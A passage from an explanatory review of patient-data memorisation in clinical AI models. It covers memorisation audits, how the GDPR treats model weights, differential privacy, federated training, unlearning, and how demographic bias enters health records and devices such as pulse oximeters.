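On the matching test, the generated codes got closer to the real ones as the prompt got longer. But the closest matches were among the least revealing histories, because they were short and full of routine laboratory tests, mostly with normal results.

For the sensitive diagnoses, the researchers varied how much of the patient's history the model received. The table gives the AUC (called AUROC in these papers), where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The last column gives the number of correct predictions that appeared in more than 30% of the simulated futures.

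| Prompt | Infectious disease | Substance abuse | Mental illness | Correct predictions above 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age only | 0.548 | 0.622 | 0.604 | 0 |
| First 10 codes | 0.672 | 0.706 | 0.669 | 63 |
| First 20 codes | 0.697 | 0.719 | 0.681 | 60 |
| First 50 codes | 0.742 | 0.751 | 0.724 | 387 |

Someone who knew only a patient's age would learn almost nothing from the model. Given 50 codes from a patient's record, the model correctly flagged 2% of the patients with a sensitive infectious disease, 8% of those with substance abuse and 11% of those with a mental illness. Between 41% and 72% of its flags were right, depending on the category. An employer could misuse these predictions, but they aren't necessarily evidence of memorisation, because any useful model predicts better with more history and the table has no held-out patients for comparison.

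The other tests found little. The program that searched the embeddings did barely better than chance, though this may have been a weak test, since the model's own predictions from the same 50 codes scored about 0.74. The membership test compared 10,000 patients from the training and test groups. Training patients scored slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant even with up to 1,024 tokens of each history.

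The model flagged no one over 85. When the researchers prompted it with diagnoses that appeared only once in the training data, two cases worried them, one of sedative dependence and one of a mild manic episode. Both diagnosis codes are strongly associated with the sensitive category, so the model may have made these predictions without having memorized the patients.

The perturbation test is meant to show whether a model's prediction for an individual patient comes from memorisation or general medical knowledge. If a model predicts hepatitis C for a patient of 52 but not for an otherwise identical patient of 51 or 53, it has probably memorised a particular patient's data. In the two cases the paper examines in detail, hepatitis C and alcohol abuse, the predictions stayed much the same at nearby ages, which suggests the model had learned a general pattern.

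This is only mildly reassuring. The team changed no demographic detail except age, because EHRMamba2 uses no others. A model that had memorised a patient's unusual sequence of codes might still reproduce what it had memorised when given a different age. The researchers also checked the method on a toy model built to memorise any sequence starting with 0 and 1. Changing the first digit cut the output that indicated memorisation from 100% to about 2.5%. However, this test relied on knowing which digit triggered the memorised output, which would not be known for a real patient.

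### How the Imperial College audit used canaries

A team at Imperial College London found a way around this problem by giving the model something to memorise that has no medical meaning. In November 2026, Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, reported on models of 49.5 million parameters that they had trained on 228,508 MIMIC-IV patients. One of the models contained canaries, which are random markers placed in training data to test for memorisation. The method works as follows:

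1. The researchers randomly assign each patient the letter A or B, with equal numbers of each.
2. They add the letter to the end of the patient's history and train the model on the result.
3. They give the trained model a patient's history without the letter and record the probabilities it assigns to A and B.
4. They convert the probability of the correct letter, relative to the other one, into a score from -1 to 1. The score is twice the probability minus 1, so a model with no preference scores 0.
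5. They repeat the test on held-out patients, who also have random letters that the model never saw.

If Calloway's letter were B and the model gave B a probability of 56%, her score would be 0.12. A single score like this isn't evidence of memorisation, because the model will give one letter a slightly higher probability for many patients by chance. But the letters have nothing to do with anyone's health, so the letter with the higher probability should be correct only about half the time. If it is correct more often than that across the whole training group, the model must have memorised something about those patients.

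The AUC for training patients rose from 0.512 early in training to 0.549 at the point where the model predicted held-out histories best. For held-out patients it stayed at about 0.5. At that point, 30,529 training patients scored above 0.1 and 22,311 scored below -0.1, a difference equal to 3.6% of the group. The model had memorised something, but very little about any one person. It gave the correct letter a probability above 75% for only one of the 228,508 patients, and it was equally confident in the wrong letter for one other.

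To show that the test could detect strong memorisation, the researchers trained a model on 1,000 patients for far too long. It recovered the letters almost perfectly, with an AUC that rounds to 1.000, but still performed at chance on patients it had not seen.

In one of two further tests on the model without canaries, the researchers gave it up to 400 tokens of a patient's history and had it predict the next 100. Its accuracy was only 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points higher for training patients than for held-out patients, and this difference appeared only when the prompt was long.

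In the other, they took 300 training patients and 300 held-out patients with a diagnosis of depression. For each patient, they prompted the model with the shortest opening that matched only that patient and generated 20 continuations. Depression appeared in 16.4% of the continuations for training patients and 16.8% for held-out patients, so there was no sign of excess disclosure. With samples this small, the test could have missed an excess of up to about 1.6 percentage points. In about a third of the patients with depression, the diagnosis first appeared after the thousandth token, which some continuations may not have reached.

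The canary result also has a limitation, which Stibbe and colleagues acknowledge. It comes from a separate model with letters added, and it shows that this model retained arbitrary letters, not diagnoses. The two models performed almost identically on clinical predictions, so they probably memorise to a similar degree. But a model might retain a rare and striking diagnosis better than a random letter, and the audit can't rule that out.

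### Why the results differ

The Yale models reproduced passages from patients' records, while the two models of coded histories showed little or no sign of memorizing individual patients. This is partly because the Yale models were trained on notes that contained full sentences and still had patient identifiers, unlike the coded MIMIC histories.

De-identification alone does not stop a model from repeating text. Li and colleagues also tested Me-LLaMA, a 13-billion-parameter model trained partly on de-identified MIMIC notes. With 50-token prompts, it reproduced a run of 30 tokens for 15% of the notes, compared with 0.1% for a smaller general model. Much of the repeated text may be standard hospital wording, but the model could also reproduce any unusual story left in a note.

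The amount of data relative to model size probably also matters a lot. Imperial's main model had about 217 parameters per patient, and the deliberately overtrained one had 49,500. The Yale team fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on data from 10,000 patients, but adjusted only a small set of added weights. *Unconditional latent diffusion models memorize patient imaging data* (2025) reports that larger datasets and smaller models also reduce memorisation in medical image generators, and that overtraining can increase it.

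Repeated passes through the data increased memorisation in the Yale experiment, but they can't explain the gap between the studies by themselves. Imperial's published settings imply that its model went through the data up to about 500 times before reaching its best point, compared with seven times at Yale. A small model trained on a large dataset may lack the room to store many individual histories, however often it goes through them.

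These studies do not settle how much larger models retain about patients. Foresight has about four parameters for each person in its data, which suggests that it could memorise very little about most of them. But that figure is an average, and the model could still memorise a few patients in detail. Larger language models also memorise more. The 70-billion-parameter version of Meditron reproduced 22% of the guideline passages, compared with 10% for the 7-billion version. None of the three studies included a determined attack. Li and colleagues say that they did not test the worst case, so their figures describe output under ordinary prompting.

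### What the attacker knows and what the model reveals

A memorisation rate doesn't measure how much harm a leak would cause. In an August 2026 framework, Tonekaboni and colleagues, now joined by legal scholars, propose judging each possible leak by how much the person asking must already know about the patient and by what the model reveals. The required knowledge ranges from nothing to private details such as a medication list. What the model reveals ranges from details that identify someone only when combined with other information to a name or address.

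The framework helps to explain why the top row of the Yale table is more worrying than the bottom row, even though its percentages are much smaller. The leaks in the bottom row require a page of someone's record, so they mostly threaten patients whose privacy has already been breached.

In one of the paper's six invented scenarios, a hospital buys a note-writing tool fine-tuned on discharge summaries that still contain identifiers. A doctor types that the patient should follow up with cardiology and accepts the suggested ending, which includes a different patient's name and a doctor's name and phone number. The doctor supplied almost no information and wasn't trying to extract anything, but another patient's details are now in the wrong chart. The Yale results make this scenario plausible, at least for models trained on identified notes.

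A model's response can also suggest that a particular patient was in its training data. For example, a researcher might test a known patient's tissue slide on a public model trained on breast cancer samples. If the model responds as it does to slides from its training data, that suggests the patient was in the cancer group, though the model reveals no image or name. The example is a little weak, because someone with a slide of a patient's breast tissue probably already knows about the cancer. The risk would be more serious if the attacker had something less revealing, such as a routine blood test.

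The framework gives no probabilities, so it can rank leaks but can't show how often they happen. Tonekaboni and colleagues also warn that language models sometimes produce close copies of text that was not in their training data, so convincing output doesn't prove a leak. An outsider usually can't check a suspicious output against the records, as the developer can, which makes a supposed leak less useful to an attacker but also harder for a patient to prove.

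### Whether a trained model is personal data

In the EU, the GDPR applies to anyone who stores, shares or runs a model if its weights count as personal data. If they don't, a hospital could publish the model without treating this as a release of patient data.

Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a July 2024 discussion paper that a language model's weights store only statistical relationships between fragments of words, and that the model contains no information about identifiable people. The model's outputs could still be personal data.

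The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, took a more cautious position that December. According to its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even if the developers never meant the model to reproduce that data. The EDPB concludes that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that authorities must decide case by case.

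A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of someone extracting personal data from it is insignificant, and so is the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. Regulators must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to obtain the data, so they may demand stronger evidence for a model that anyone can download than for one that only a hospital's employees can access.

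The EDPB applies this test to every person in the training data, a demanding standard that none of the three studies could satisfy. The Imperial audit shows that its model retained little on average, but a regulator would also want to know the most it retained about any one patient. A hospital that fine-tuned a model on identified notes, as the Yale team did, would have great difficulty calling that model anonymous.

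The consequences of unlawful training also depend on whether the model retains personal data. According to the EDPB, if a developer violates the GDPR in training a model but then makes it truly anonymous, the violation should not affect the model's later use. If the model still contains personal data, a hospital that adopts it from another developer should check that it was trained lawfully.

Two later court rulings have different implications for trained models. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held in *EDPS v SRB* that whether pseudonymised data are personal data for a particular holder depends on whether that holder could reasonably identify the people concerned. The case was about comments from a bank's shareholders and creditors, not AI, but by the same reasoning a model might be personal data for the hospital that has the original records and not for a company that has no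 way to recognise anyone in the model's output. In November 2025, a Munich court found that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics in their parameters. That was a first-instance copyright ruling, but it weakens the claim that weights can never hold specific content.

The law may also change. Rijo (2026) describes in *Explaining Digital Omnibus* a package that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to amend the GDPR and other digital laws. It would change the definition of personal data so that information is not personal for an organisation that can't reasonably identify the people in it. The member states agreed their own position in October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that they chose to keep the existing definition and add standards for pseudonymisation. If that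 version survives the negotiations with the European Parliament, the case-by-case test for models will probably stay.

Another part of the member states' text would make it easier to use personal data for AI. The privacy group noyb, a fierce critic, argues in *AI* (2026) that companies could automatically claim a "legitimate interest" in such processing, with no real safeguards. Its account is one-sided, and the effect may be smaller on patient records than on social media posts, because health data need a separate exception in addition to the lawful basis that a legitimate interest provides.

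## Methods that limit leakage, and what they cost

A hospital that trains a model on patient notes can make the model retain less about each patient, or it can restrict who uses the model. Differential privacy limits what the model retains and, unlike most other methods, offers a mathematical guarantee. In tests on clinical notes, however, it has often reduced accuracy so much that the model would be of little use.

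### What differential privacy promises

Suppose a hospital trains a model twice, once with Ruth Calloway's record and once without it. Differential privacy limits how much the two results can differ. If they are nearly the same, nobody can learn much from the model that depends on her record in particular. Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues (2026), in *Differential privacy for medical deep learning*, a review of 74 studies, give the standard definition:

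P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

M is the training procedure, D and D′ are two datasets that differ by one record, and S is any set of possible results. The formula compares probabilities because private training adds random noise, so the same data can produce different models. The formula must also hold with D and D′ swapped.

Epsilon (ε) controls how far the two probabilities can differ. At an ε of 1, no result can be more than about 2.7 times as likely with Calloway's record as without it (ignoring δ). At an ε of 8, the factor is about 2,981. An attacker who starts out 50% sure that her record was in the data could become at most 73% sure at an ε of 1, 88% sure at 2 and 99.97% sure at 8. An ε of 8 therefore gives a very weak theoretical guarantee, although the attacks researchers have tried usually achieve far less than it allows.

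Delta (δ) is a small allowance for results that break this limit. Mohammadi and colleagues recommend a δ of no more than 1 divided by the number of records. Even that is generous, because a procedure that published one full record, chosen at random from 10,000, would meet the definition with a δ of 1/10,000.

Differential privacy's guarantee doesn't cover everything a model might reveal about a patient. *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* (Watson, 2026) contrasts it with an older goal, associated with the statistician Tore Dalenius, that published data should reveal nothing new about anyone. No useful medical data can meet that goal. Differential privacy allows a model to learn that uncontrolled diabetes damages the kidneys, and an insurer who knows about Calloway's diabetes can then draw conclusions about her kidneys, even if she was never in the data.

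### Private training, step by step

Ordinary training shows the model a batch of examples and computes a gradient, which is the change to the weights that would make the model predict those examples better. The usual private version, DP-SGD, changes this in a few places:

1. The software picks a random batch of notes and computes a separate gradient for each one.
2. It clips each gradient to a maximum length. If the limit is 1 and Calloway's note produces a gradient of length 4, the software shrinks it to a quarter of its size. It leaves a gradient of length 0.6 alone.
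3. It adds the clipped gradients together, adds random noise in proportion to the limit, and divides by the number of notes.
4. It updates the weights with the result.
5. It adds the privacy spent in this step to a running total, and stops training when the total reaches the chosen ε.

With a batch of B notes, a clipping limit C and a noise level σ, the noisy gradient is:

g̃ = (1/B) × [Σ gᵢ × min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + N(0, σ²C²I)]

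Clipping limits how much any note can change the model, and the noise hides what remains of its effect.

The simplest way to track the total privacy loss is to add up the ε of every training step, but this overstates it. For 1,000 steps at 0.01 each, the sum would be 10. Under the tighter accounting that Mohammadi and colleagues describe, the total grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps, which would bring it to about 0.3. People can query the trained model as often as they like without weakening the privacy guarantee, but further training on the same patients adds to the total.

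### Protecting a note or protecting a patient

The definition protects one "record", and developers choose what counts as a record. Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Mind the Privacy Unit!* that most work on language models treats each piece of text as a record. If a hospital does this with clinical notes, patients with more notes get less protection.

By the simplest calculation, a guarantee of ε per note becomes kε for a patient with k notes. If Calloway had 50 notes and ε were 1 per note, her guarantee could be as weak as ε = 50. A result could then be about 5 × 10²¹ times as likely with her notes as without them, which is no protection. The allowance δ grows even faster. Tighter calculations exist for DP-SGD, so 50 is an upper limit, but patients with the most notes, who are often the sickest, are still the least protected.

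The guarantee should therefore be per patient. One way is to cap the number of notes from each patient and add enough noise to mask that many notes. Another is to pick a batch of patients instead of notes, average the gradients from several of each patient's notes, and clip the average. Calloway's 50 notes could then change the model no more than another patient's single note could.

Chua and colleagues tested both approaches on emails and book summaries. The number of emails per sender varied widely, as the number of records per patient probably does, with a median of two and a maximum of 5,049. The version capped at ten emails per sender, with an ε of 8, had a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) of 28.5, compared with 19.5 without privacy protection.

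A vendor's claim to use differential privacy means little unless the vendor also states ε, δ and the unit of protection. NIST, the US standards agency, published Near, Darais and colleagues' *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (2025) to help buyers judge such claims. NIST gives the example of a vendor who promises that nobody in a database can ever be re-identified.

### How much accuracy private training costs on clinical notes

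*How to Train Private Clinical Language Models* (Dufour and Duncan, 2025) compared three privacy-preserving methods on the same task. A model with 1 billion parameters read MIMIC discharge summaries and assigned diagnosis codes from the 50 most common. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1. Without privacy protection, the model scored 0.521.

| Private method | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 6 |
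|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD on the model itself | 0.258 | 0.279 | 0.304 |
| Distillation from larger private models | 0.217 | 0.289 | 0.330 |
| Training on private synthetic notes | 0.220 | 0.228 | 0.222 |

In distillation, two larger models train on the real notes with differential privacy. One then generates synthetic notes, the other scores how well each code fits them, and the small model learns from the notes and scores. This worked best at an ε of 4 or 6, but the small model still kept only 63% of the accuracy it had without privacy. It also took 38 to 49 hours to train, compared with three hours for the ordinary model.

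Private training reduced the AUC of a membership inference attack from 0.565 to about 0.5, which is chance. A hospital might reasonably decide that this small measured benefit did not justify losing a third or more of the model's accuracy. The case for private training is that its guarantee also covers stronger attacks that nobody has tried yet. In this study, however, the guarantee applied to each summary separately, so it was weaker for patients with several hospital stays.

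The scores are low partly because the model read only the first 512 tokens of each summary, about 17% of the text. In *Can large language models be privacy preserving and fair medical coders?*, Dadsetan, Soleymani and colleagues (2024) started from a much better model but saw a larger drop, with their best model's F1 falling from 73.6% to 27.2% at an ε of just under 10. They trained on 8,066 hospital admissions, compared with Dufour and Duncan's 44,778 summaries, and private training generally does worse with less data because there are fewer real gradients to outweigh the noise.

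Differential privacy reduces performance less on medical images. In one study in Mohammadi and colleagues' review, the AUC for reading chest X-rays fell from 89.7% to 87.4% at an ε of 7.9, and to 84.0% at an ε of 0.5. Dadsetan and colleagues cite a suggestion that health data are difficult because they contain so many rare cases. Clinical notes may be an extreme example, since much of their value is in details that few patients share.

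### Adding noise to the notes themselves

A hospital that wants to share notes can apply the noise directly to the words. *Differentially Private De-identification of Dutch Clinical Notes* (Miranda, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested two ways of doing this on 102 intensive-care notes. One converts each word into a list of numbers, adds noise to the numbers, and substitutes the word whose own numbers are closest to the result. The other picks a random substitute from a list of similar words.

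The researchers then trained models on the altered notes to label drugs and disorders, and to tell whether a drug had caused a disorder or was treating it. On the original notes, the F1 scores were 0.91 for labelling and 0.62 for identifying the relationships. The best results with noise were 0.51 and 0.33, both at an ε of 512. These ε values aren't directly comparable with those for private training, because the noise applies to individual words. Miranda and colleagues acknowledge that the theoretical privacy guarantee weakens above an ε of about 10, but at an ε of 8 the text was almost useless.

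Adding noise to raw notes also protected privacy poorly. At the weakest settings, one method left more than 70% of the identifiers exposed. Redacting the notes with a language model before adding noise kept this below 10%.

Redaction without noise kept the notes useful, with F1 scores of 0.97 and 0.59. The 0.97 is higher than the score on the original notes, probably because the test set was small. But even GPT-4o, which leaked the least, missed 310 of 879 marked items and wrongly removed 4,848 others. The scoring counted any leftover fragment of an identifier as a leak. For notes like these, improving redaction still seems more promising than adding noise.

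### Synthetic notes

A hospital can train a model to write synthetic notes and share those instead of altered real ones, but the model may copy from the notes it was trained on. Wu, Schlegel and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Generation of Clinical Narratives from Medical Terminologies*, inserted five canaries containing invented personal details into their training notes, repeating each 100 times. Three of the five reappeared in the synthetic notes when the model was trained without differential privacy, and none did when it was trained with differential privacy at an ε of 8.

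One generator of synthetic notes writes each note section by section from a list of medical terms. Models trained to assign 20 broad groups of diagnosis codes had an F1 of 57% when trained on real notes and between 52% and 55% when trained on fully private synthetic notes at an ε of 2, 5 or 8.

This result looks far better than Dufour and Duncan's, but the test was much easier and used only 204 real notes. The test also barely distinguished good synthetic notes from bad ones. A rival method scored 51% at an ε of 2, although its notes hardly resembled real ones by the researchers' own measures. When every code group counted equally, the private synthetic notes gave an AUC of about 50%, no better than chance, while real notes gave 59%.

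Two physicians reviewed samples of the synthetic notes. One found no clinical problems in 45% of them, but the reviewers found conflicting medications and omeprazole, a stomach drug, described as an antibiotic. Such notes might be good enough for testing software, but they are a risky source of medical facts. Wu and colleagues say their guarantee applies to each note, not to each patient.

Differentially private training doesn't reliably keep identifiers out of synthetic notes. In *Assessment of differentially private fine-tuning of large language models*, Sarkar, Sarmin and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on 1,304 notes whose identifiers had been replaced with realistic substitutes. They prompted the models to generate synthetic notes using key phrases from each original, with any identifiers removed. With Llama 3.1 at an ε of 1, identifiers from 27 of the original notes reappeared,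 almost as many as the 29 without differential privacy. The protection worked better for GPT-2 Large, reducing the number from 49 to 15.

Sarkar and colleagues explain that the guarantee covers a whole note, whereas they were counting single names and places. A model can learn a doctor's name from hundreds of notes without depending on any one of them. If many patients mentioned the harbour fire in Calloway's town, a model could learn about it in the same way, even with a per-patient guarantee.

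Some of the 27 cases may not be leaks. In one published example, the prompt described a patient who worked "at Alaska", and the model wrote "Alaska Airlines". The original note said "Alaska Air", but a model not trained on the note could have written the same thing. The published counts include no such model for comparison. When the researchers left identifiers in the prompts, the count for Llama 3.1 rose from 27 to 293, so a hospital needs to remove identifiers from its prompts as well as its training notes.

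*Training a Large Language Model for Medical Coding* (2026), by staff at the health software company Veradigm and the data company Snowflake, reports an F1 above 0.70 after fine-tuning on synthetic records derived from real ones. This is a good result for medical coding, but it does not show that the synthetic records protect the privacy of the patients in the original records.

### Whether the noise costs small groups more

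Private training is likely to hurt small groups most. In a batch of 1,000 patients with a clipping limit of 1, the 980 patients in the majority can together push the model by up to 980 in any one direction, while 20 patients from a minority group can push it by up to 20. If the noise is typically about 10, it hardly affects what the model learns from the majority but could easily obscure what it learns from the minority. Clipping makes this worse because it shrinks the largest gradients most, and those tend to come from patients the model predicts badly.

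The limited evidence from patient data mostly points the same way. Dadsetan and colleagues found that private training increased the gap in recall between male and female patients from 0.0 to 3.4 percentage points in one model and from 0.4 to 3.6 in another. The effect on gaps between ethnic groups depended on the model. Group size can't easily explain the gap between the sexes, because women are not a small minority in MIMIC. The gap is also small compared with the 46-point fall in the first model's overall F1.

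Dadsetan and colleagues also describe a 2021 study by Suriyakumar and colleagues on medical images and time series. With ordinary training, the data that most influenced predictions for Black patients came from other Black patients, but with private training it came from white patients. *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026) cites similar findings that private synthetic data can maintain overall accuracy but often worsens fairness for minority groups.

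Only five of the studies in Mohammadi and colleagues' review examined fairness under differential privacy, and the effects varied. In speech recordings, the noise harmed some age groups more than others. Dufour and Duncan's results suggest only a slightly larger drop in performance for rarer diagnoses. With distillation at an ε of 6, the model kept 63% of its ordinary F1 overall and 61% when every code counted equally. But all 50 codes were common, so these results are weak evidence about rare diseases.

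Differential privacy conflicts with accuracy for small groups partly because of how it is defined. It hides whatever depends on one patient, and if only three patients have a disease, most of what a model could learn about it depends on each of them. These patients may also need privacy most, because their records are the easiest to recognise. More data from small groups would help with both problems. Mohammadi and colleagues report that starting from a model already trained on public data also reduces the accuracy loss. Before using a model trained with differential privacy, a hospital should measure its accuracy for each group, since a good average could hide poor results for the smallest ones.

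### Keeping the records where they are

Federated training lets several hospitals build one model without pooling their records, so there is no central database to steal or misuse. A coordinator sends the model to each hospital, which trains it on local records and returns only the changes to the weights. The coordinator combines the changes, sends out the new version, and repeats the cycle.

*HIV-PrivFed* explains that even when records stay at each hospital, the model changes that hospitals send can reveal details of the training data. Secure aggregation combines these changes so that the coordinator can't inspect any one hospital's contribution, but it doesn't stop the finished model from memorising patients' data. For that, the hospitals still need differential privacy. If they don't trust the coordinator, each hospital can add noise to its changes before sending them. This reduces accuracy,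 which matters most at sites with few patients.

A hospital can keep notes away from outside companies by running a model on its own machines, but it then has to pay for the hardware and the staff to maintain it, and may have to use a less capable model. A locally fine-tuned model could still put one patient's details into another's chart.

In a secure research environment, such as the one that holds Foresight, researchers analyse the data inside the environment and can take out only what the operator approves. This works well for a table of averages, which staff can read and check. Nobody can check a file of 243 million weights that way, so it is safest to keep the model inside too, although this slows research and limits outside testing.

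### Controls on a finished model

A developer who offers a model as an online service can check who uses it, limit the number of queries and look for signs of an attack. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can test the model without limit, modify it and pass it on. Tonekaboni and colleagues therefore treat downloadable weights as a greater risk. Sharing the weights only with approved researchers is a reasonable compromise, but it depends on every recipient keeping the file safe, and the developer can't recall a leaked copy.

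An output filter scans the model's answers and blocks anything that looks like patient information. It can catch a phone number or medical record number fairly easily, but would probably let through a sentence about a retired ferry engineer whose husband died in a fire. Tonekaboni and colleagues regard filters as a supplement, because the information stays in the weights and a persistent user may find a way round them. Someone who has downloaded the model can run it without the filter.

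Unlearning is meant to remove the influence of a patient's record after training, for example when she withdraws consent, without the expense of retraining the whole model. In 2021 Bourtoule and colleagues proposed splitting the data into parts and training a separate model on each. Deleting the patient's record then means retraining only the model that used it, although models trained on smaller parts may be less accurate.

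Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing weights until the model no longer seems to retain the content. This takes much less computation but can fail without anyone noticing. In 2024 Zhang and colleagues tested several methods on news articles and books, and found that the models retained about 21% of the content that was supposed to be removed. When the weights were compressed to save memory, as is routine, this rose to 83%. A hospital that relied on such a method could tell Calloway in good faith that it had removed her data when the model still retained it.

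At the accuracy levels reported so far, private training is hard to justify for a notes model that only a hospital's own staff will use. De-identifying the notes, avoiding unnecessary passes through the data and controlling access would reduce accuracy much less. Private training is easier to justify when a developer plans to publish the weights, because access controls and filters stop working once anyone can download the model. If the private version is too inaccurate to be useful, not publishing is safer.

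| Method | Risk it addresses | Main cost | Strength of the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private training | The model reveals what one patient's record contains, or that it was in the data | Large accuracy losses on notes, possibly worse for small groups | Mathematical, but weak if ε is large or the unit is a single note |
| Noise added to the text | Shared notes expose identifiers or wording | Most of the clinical meaning at strict settings | Very weak at settings that leave the text usable |
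| Synthetic notes with private training | Recipients see real notes, or the generator copies them | Clinical errors and lost detail | Mathematical, with the same limits as private training; names can still appear |
| Synthetic notes without it | Recipients see real notes | Clinical errors and lost detail | None |
| Federated training | Someone steals or misuses a central pool of records | Coordination between hospitals | None by itself |
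| Model run inside the hospital | An outside company stores or reuses patient text | Hardware, staff and perhaps a less capable model | As good as the hospital's security; no limit on memorisation |
| Secure research environment | Researchers copy records or weights | Slower research and less outside testing | Strong against copying if well run; no limit on memorisation |
| Restricted release of weights | Strangers probe the model without limit | Fewer people can check or reuse it | Contractual; lost if a copy escapes |
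| Output filter | The model's answers contain recognisable identifiers | Missed details and false alarms | Weak; useless once weights are public |
| Retraining without a record | The model retains a patient who has withdrawn | Up to the full cost of training | Strong for the new model; none for old copies |
| Approximate unlearning | The model retains a patient who has withdrawn | Testing and some loss of accuracy | Weak and hard to verify |

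## How demographic bias gets into records and models

Privacy-preserving training can make a model less accurate for small groups of patients, but many of the gaps between groups start earlier, in the records. A record depends on whether the patient reached a doctor, which tests the doctor ordered and how the doctor described the visit. If any of these differ by race, sex or income for reasons unrelated to illness, a model trained on the records learns the difference as if it were medically meaningful. Developers can add further bias when they choose what the model should predict, and a general language model already has some from the text it was trained on before it was given any patient records.

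### Who is in the records

People who can't afford care, or live far from it, have short records or none, and a model can easily misclassify people with short records as healthy. Beach, Harrigian and colleagues (2025), in *Racial bias in clinician assessment of patient credibility*, analysed 13 million notes on 1.5 million patients of a large health system in the mid-Atlantic United States. Their counts give an average of about 4.7 notes for each uninsured patient and 7.0 for each patient with commercial insurance. Differences in age or health may explain part of this gap, and the counts exclude people who never used the health system. Note counts don't follow race in a simple way, since Black patients had about 9.7 notes each, White patients 8.4 and Hispanic patients 6.4.

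Research datasets narrow the population further because so many come from a few academic hospitals. Even within one hospital, the mix of patients depends on the department. In *Write It Like You See It*, Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022) used intensive-care notes from MIMIC, the Boston database, and about 10% of their patients were Black. In *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*, Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024) studied emergency visits to the same hospital, and Black patients made 27% of those visits. Both studies included only Black and White patients. They cover different years, and the second figure counts visits rather than patients, but a model trained on the intensive-care notes would still learn from a different population than one trained on the emergency records.

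Studies often exclude the smallest groups altogether. In *Bias in vital signs?*, Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) started with intensive-care records from 208 American hospitals. Of the 10,763 stays they kept, 85% were of White patients. They left out Asian American and Native American patients because only 177 and 84, respectively, had the necessary data. This was statistically reasonable, but it means their results don't cover those groups.

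### Tests that nobody ordered

To train a model to detect a disease, developers need a label for each patient that records whether the patient has it. They often take these labels from test results and count untested patients as healthy. Chang and Sjoding (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, point out that this labels some sick patients as healthy, more often in groups that doctors test less.

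Suppose two groups of 1,000 patients each include 100 people with a serious blood infection. Doctors test 90 of the infected patients in one group and 70 in the other. The records then show 90 and 70 cases, and a model trained on them estimates a 22% lower risk for the less-tested group, although the real risk is the same in both.

Chang and colleagues compared testing in emergency visits by Black and White patients matched on age, sex, main complaint and urgency score. At a Boston hospital, doctors ordered a blood culture, which looks for infection, in 10.3% of White patients' visits and 9.5% of Black patients' visits. They ordered a complete blood count in 63.0% of White patients' visits and 61.3% of Black patients' visits. They ordered troponin, a test for heart damage, more often for Black patients (19.3%) than for White patients (17.2%). Patterns were similar at a Michigan hospital.

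These gaps are small. Before matching, the gap in blood count testing was nine percentage points, so age, sex, complaint and urgency accounted for most of it. Still, Black patients had about 8% fewer blood cultures than similar White patients. The study can't show which rate was right, since some White patients may have had unnecessary tests. It also didn't measure the effect on any model, which would require knowing who was really ill.

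### Pulse oximeters and skin colour

Some devices are less accurate for some patients. A pulse oximeter estimates the oxygen in the blood by shining two wavelengths of light through a finger and measuring how much is absorbed. Melanin, the pigment that darkens skin, can skew the estimate. *Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry* (Benner, Goel and Rea, 2026) links the error to light sources that emit a range of wavelengths, and suggests that single-wavelength sources could reduce it.

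In *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026) tested five oximeter models that the NHS had given to Covid patients for use at home. They compared the readings with blood samples from 903 intensive-care patients in England and measured skin tone with an instrument instead of relying on race. On average, the oximeters read 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher for patients with darker skin.

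Even small errors in pulse oximeter readings matter near the thresholds for seeking help. The NHS told patients at home to seek medical help at a reading of 94% or below. When the true oxygen level was 92% or lower, the oximeters read above 94% in 7.6% to 62.2% of measurements for darker skin, depending on the device, and in 1.2% to 26.9% for lighter skin. However, patients with darker skin got fewer false alarms.

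Martin and colleagues did not test the hospitals' own monitors, but *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes* (Parr, Beech and colleagues, 2024) pooled 15 studies of hospital patients. It found that low oxygen missed by the oximeter was 1.67 times as common among Black patients as among White patients.

When a pulse oximeter overestimates a patient's oxygen saturation, the falsely high reading enters the record, and a model trained on that record usually can't distinguish a true 95% from a false one. The US Food and Drug Administration's page *Pulse Oximeters* describes draft guidance from January 2025 on how manufacturers should test the devices. Better oximeters would improve future records but would not correct the readings already stored.

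### How clinicians describe patients

Ruth Calloway's doctor described her in a note as "noncompliant with metformin". The doctor could have written that she stopped taking it because it made her sick, which records the same fact without blaming her.

In *Negative Patient Descriptors*, Sun, Oliwa and colleagues (2022) searched 40,113 notes on 18,459 patients at a Chicago medical centre for 15 terms that can be negative, including "noncompliant", "refused" and "agitated". They labelled 6,818 sentences by hand and trained software to tell negative uses ("poorly compliant") from positive or irrelevant ones ("a non-compliant balloon"). After they adjusted for age, sex, insurance, illness and other factors, Black patients' odds of being described negatively were 2.54 times those of White patients. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. In absolute terms,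 the difference was about 5.6 extra negative notes per 100 patients.

Beach and colleagues looked more narrowly at language that casts doubt on what a patient reports, such as "claims", "insists" or "poor historian". Fewer than 1% of the 13 million notes contained any. The adjusted odds of a note containing such language were 1.29 times as high for Black patients as for White patients, and 0.85 times as high for Asian patients. Terms for drug-seeking were an exception, as they were less likely to appear in Black patients' notes than in other patients'.

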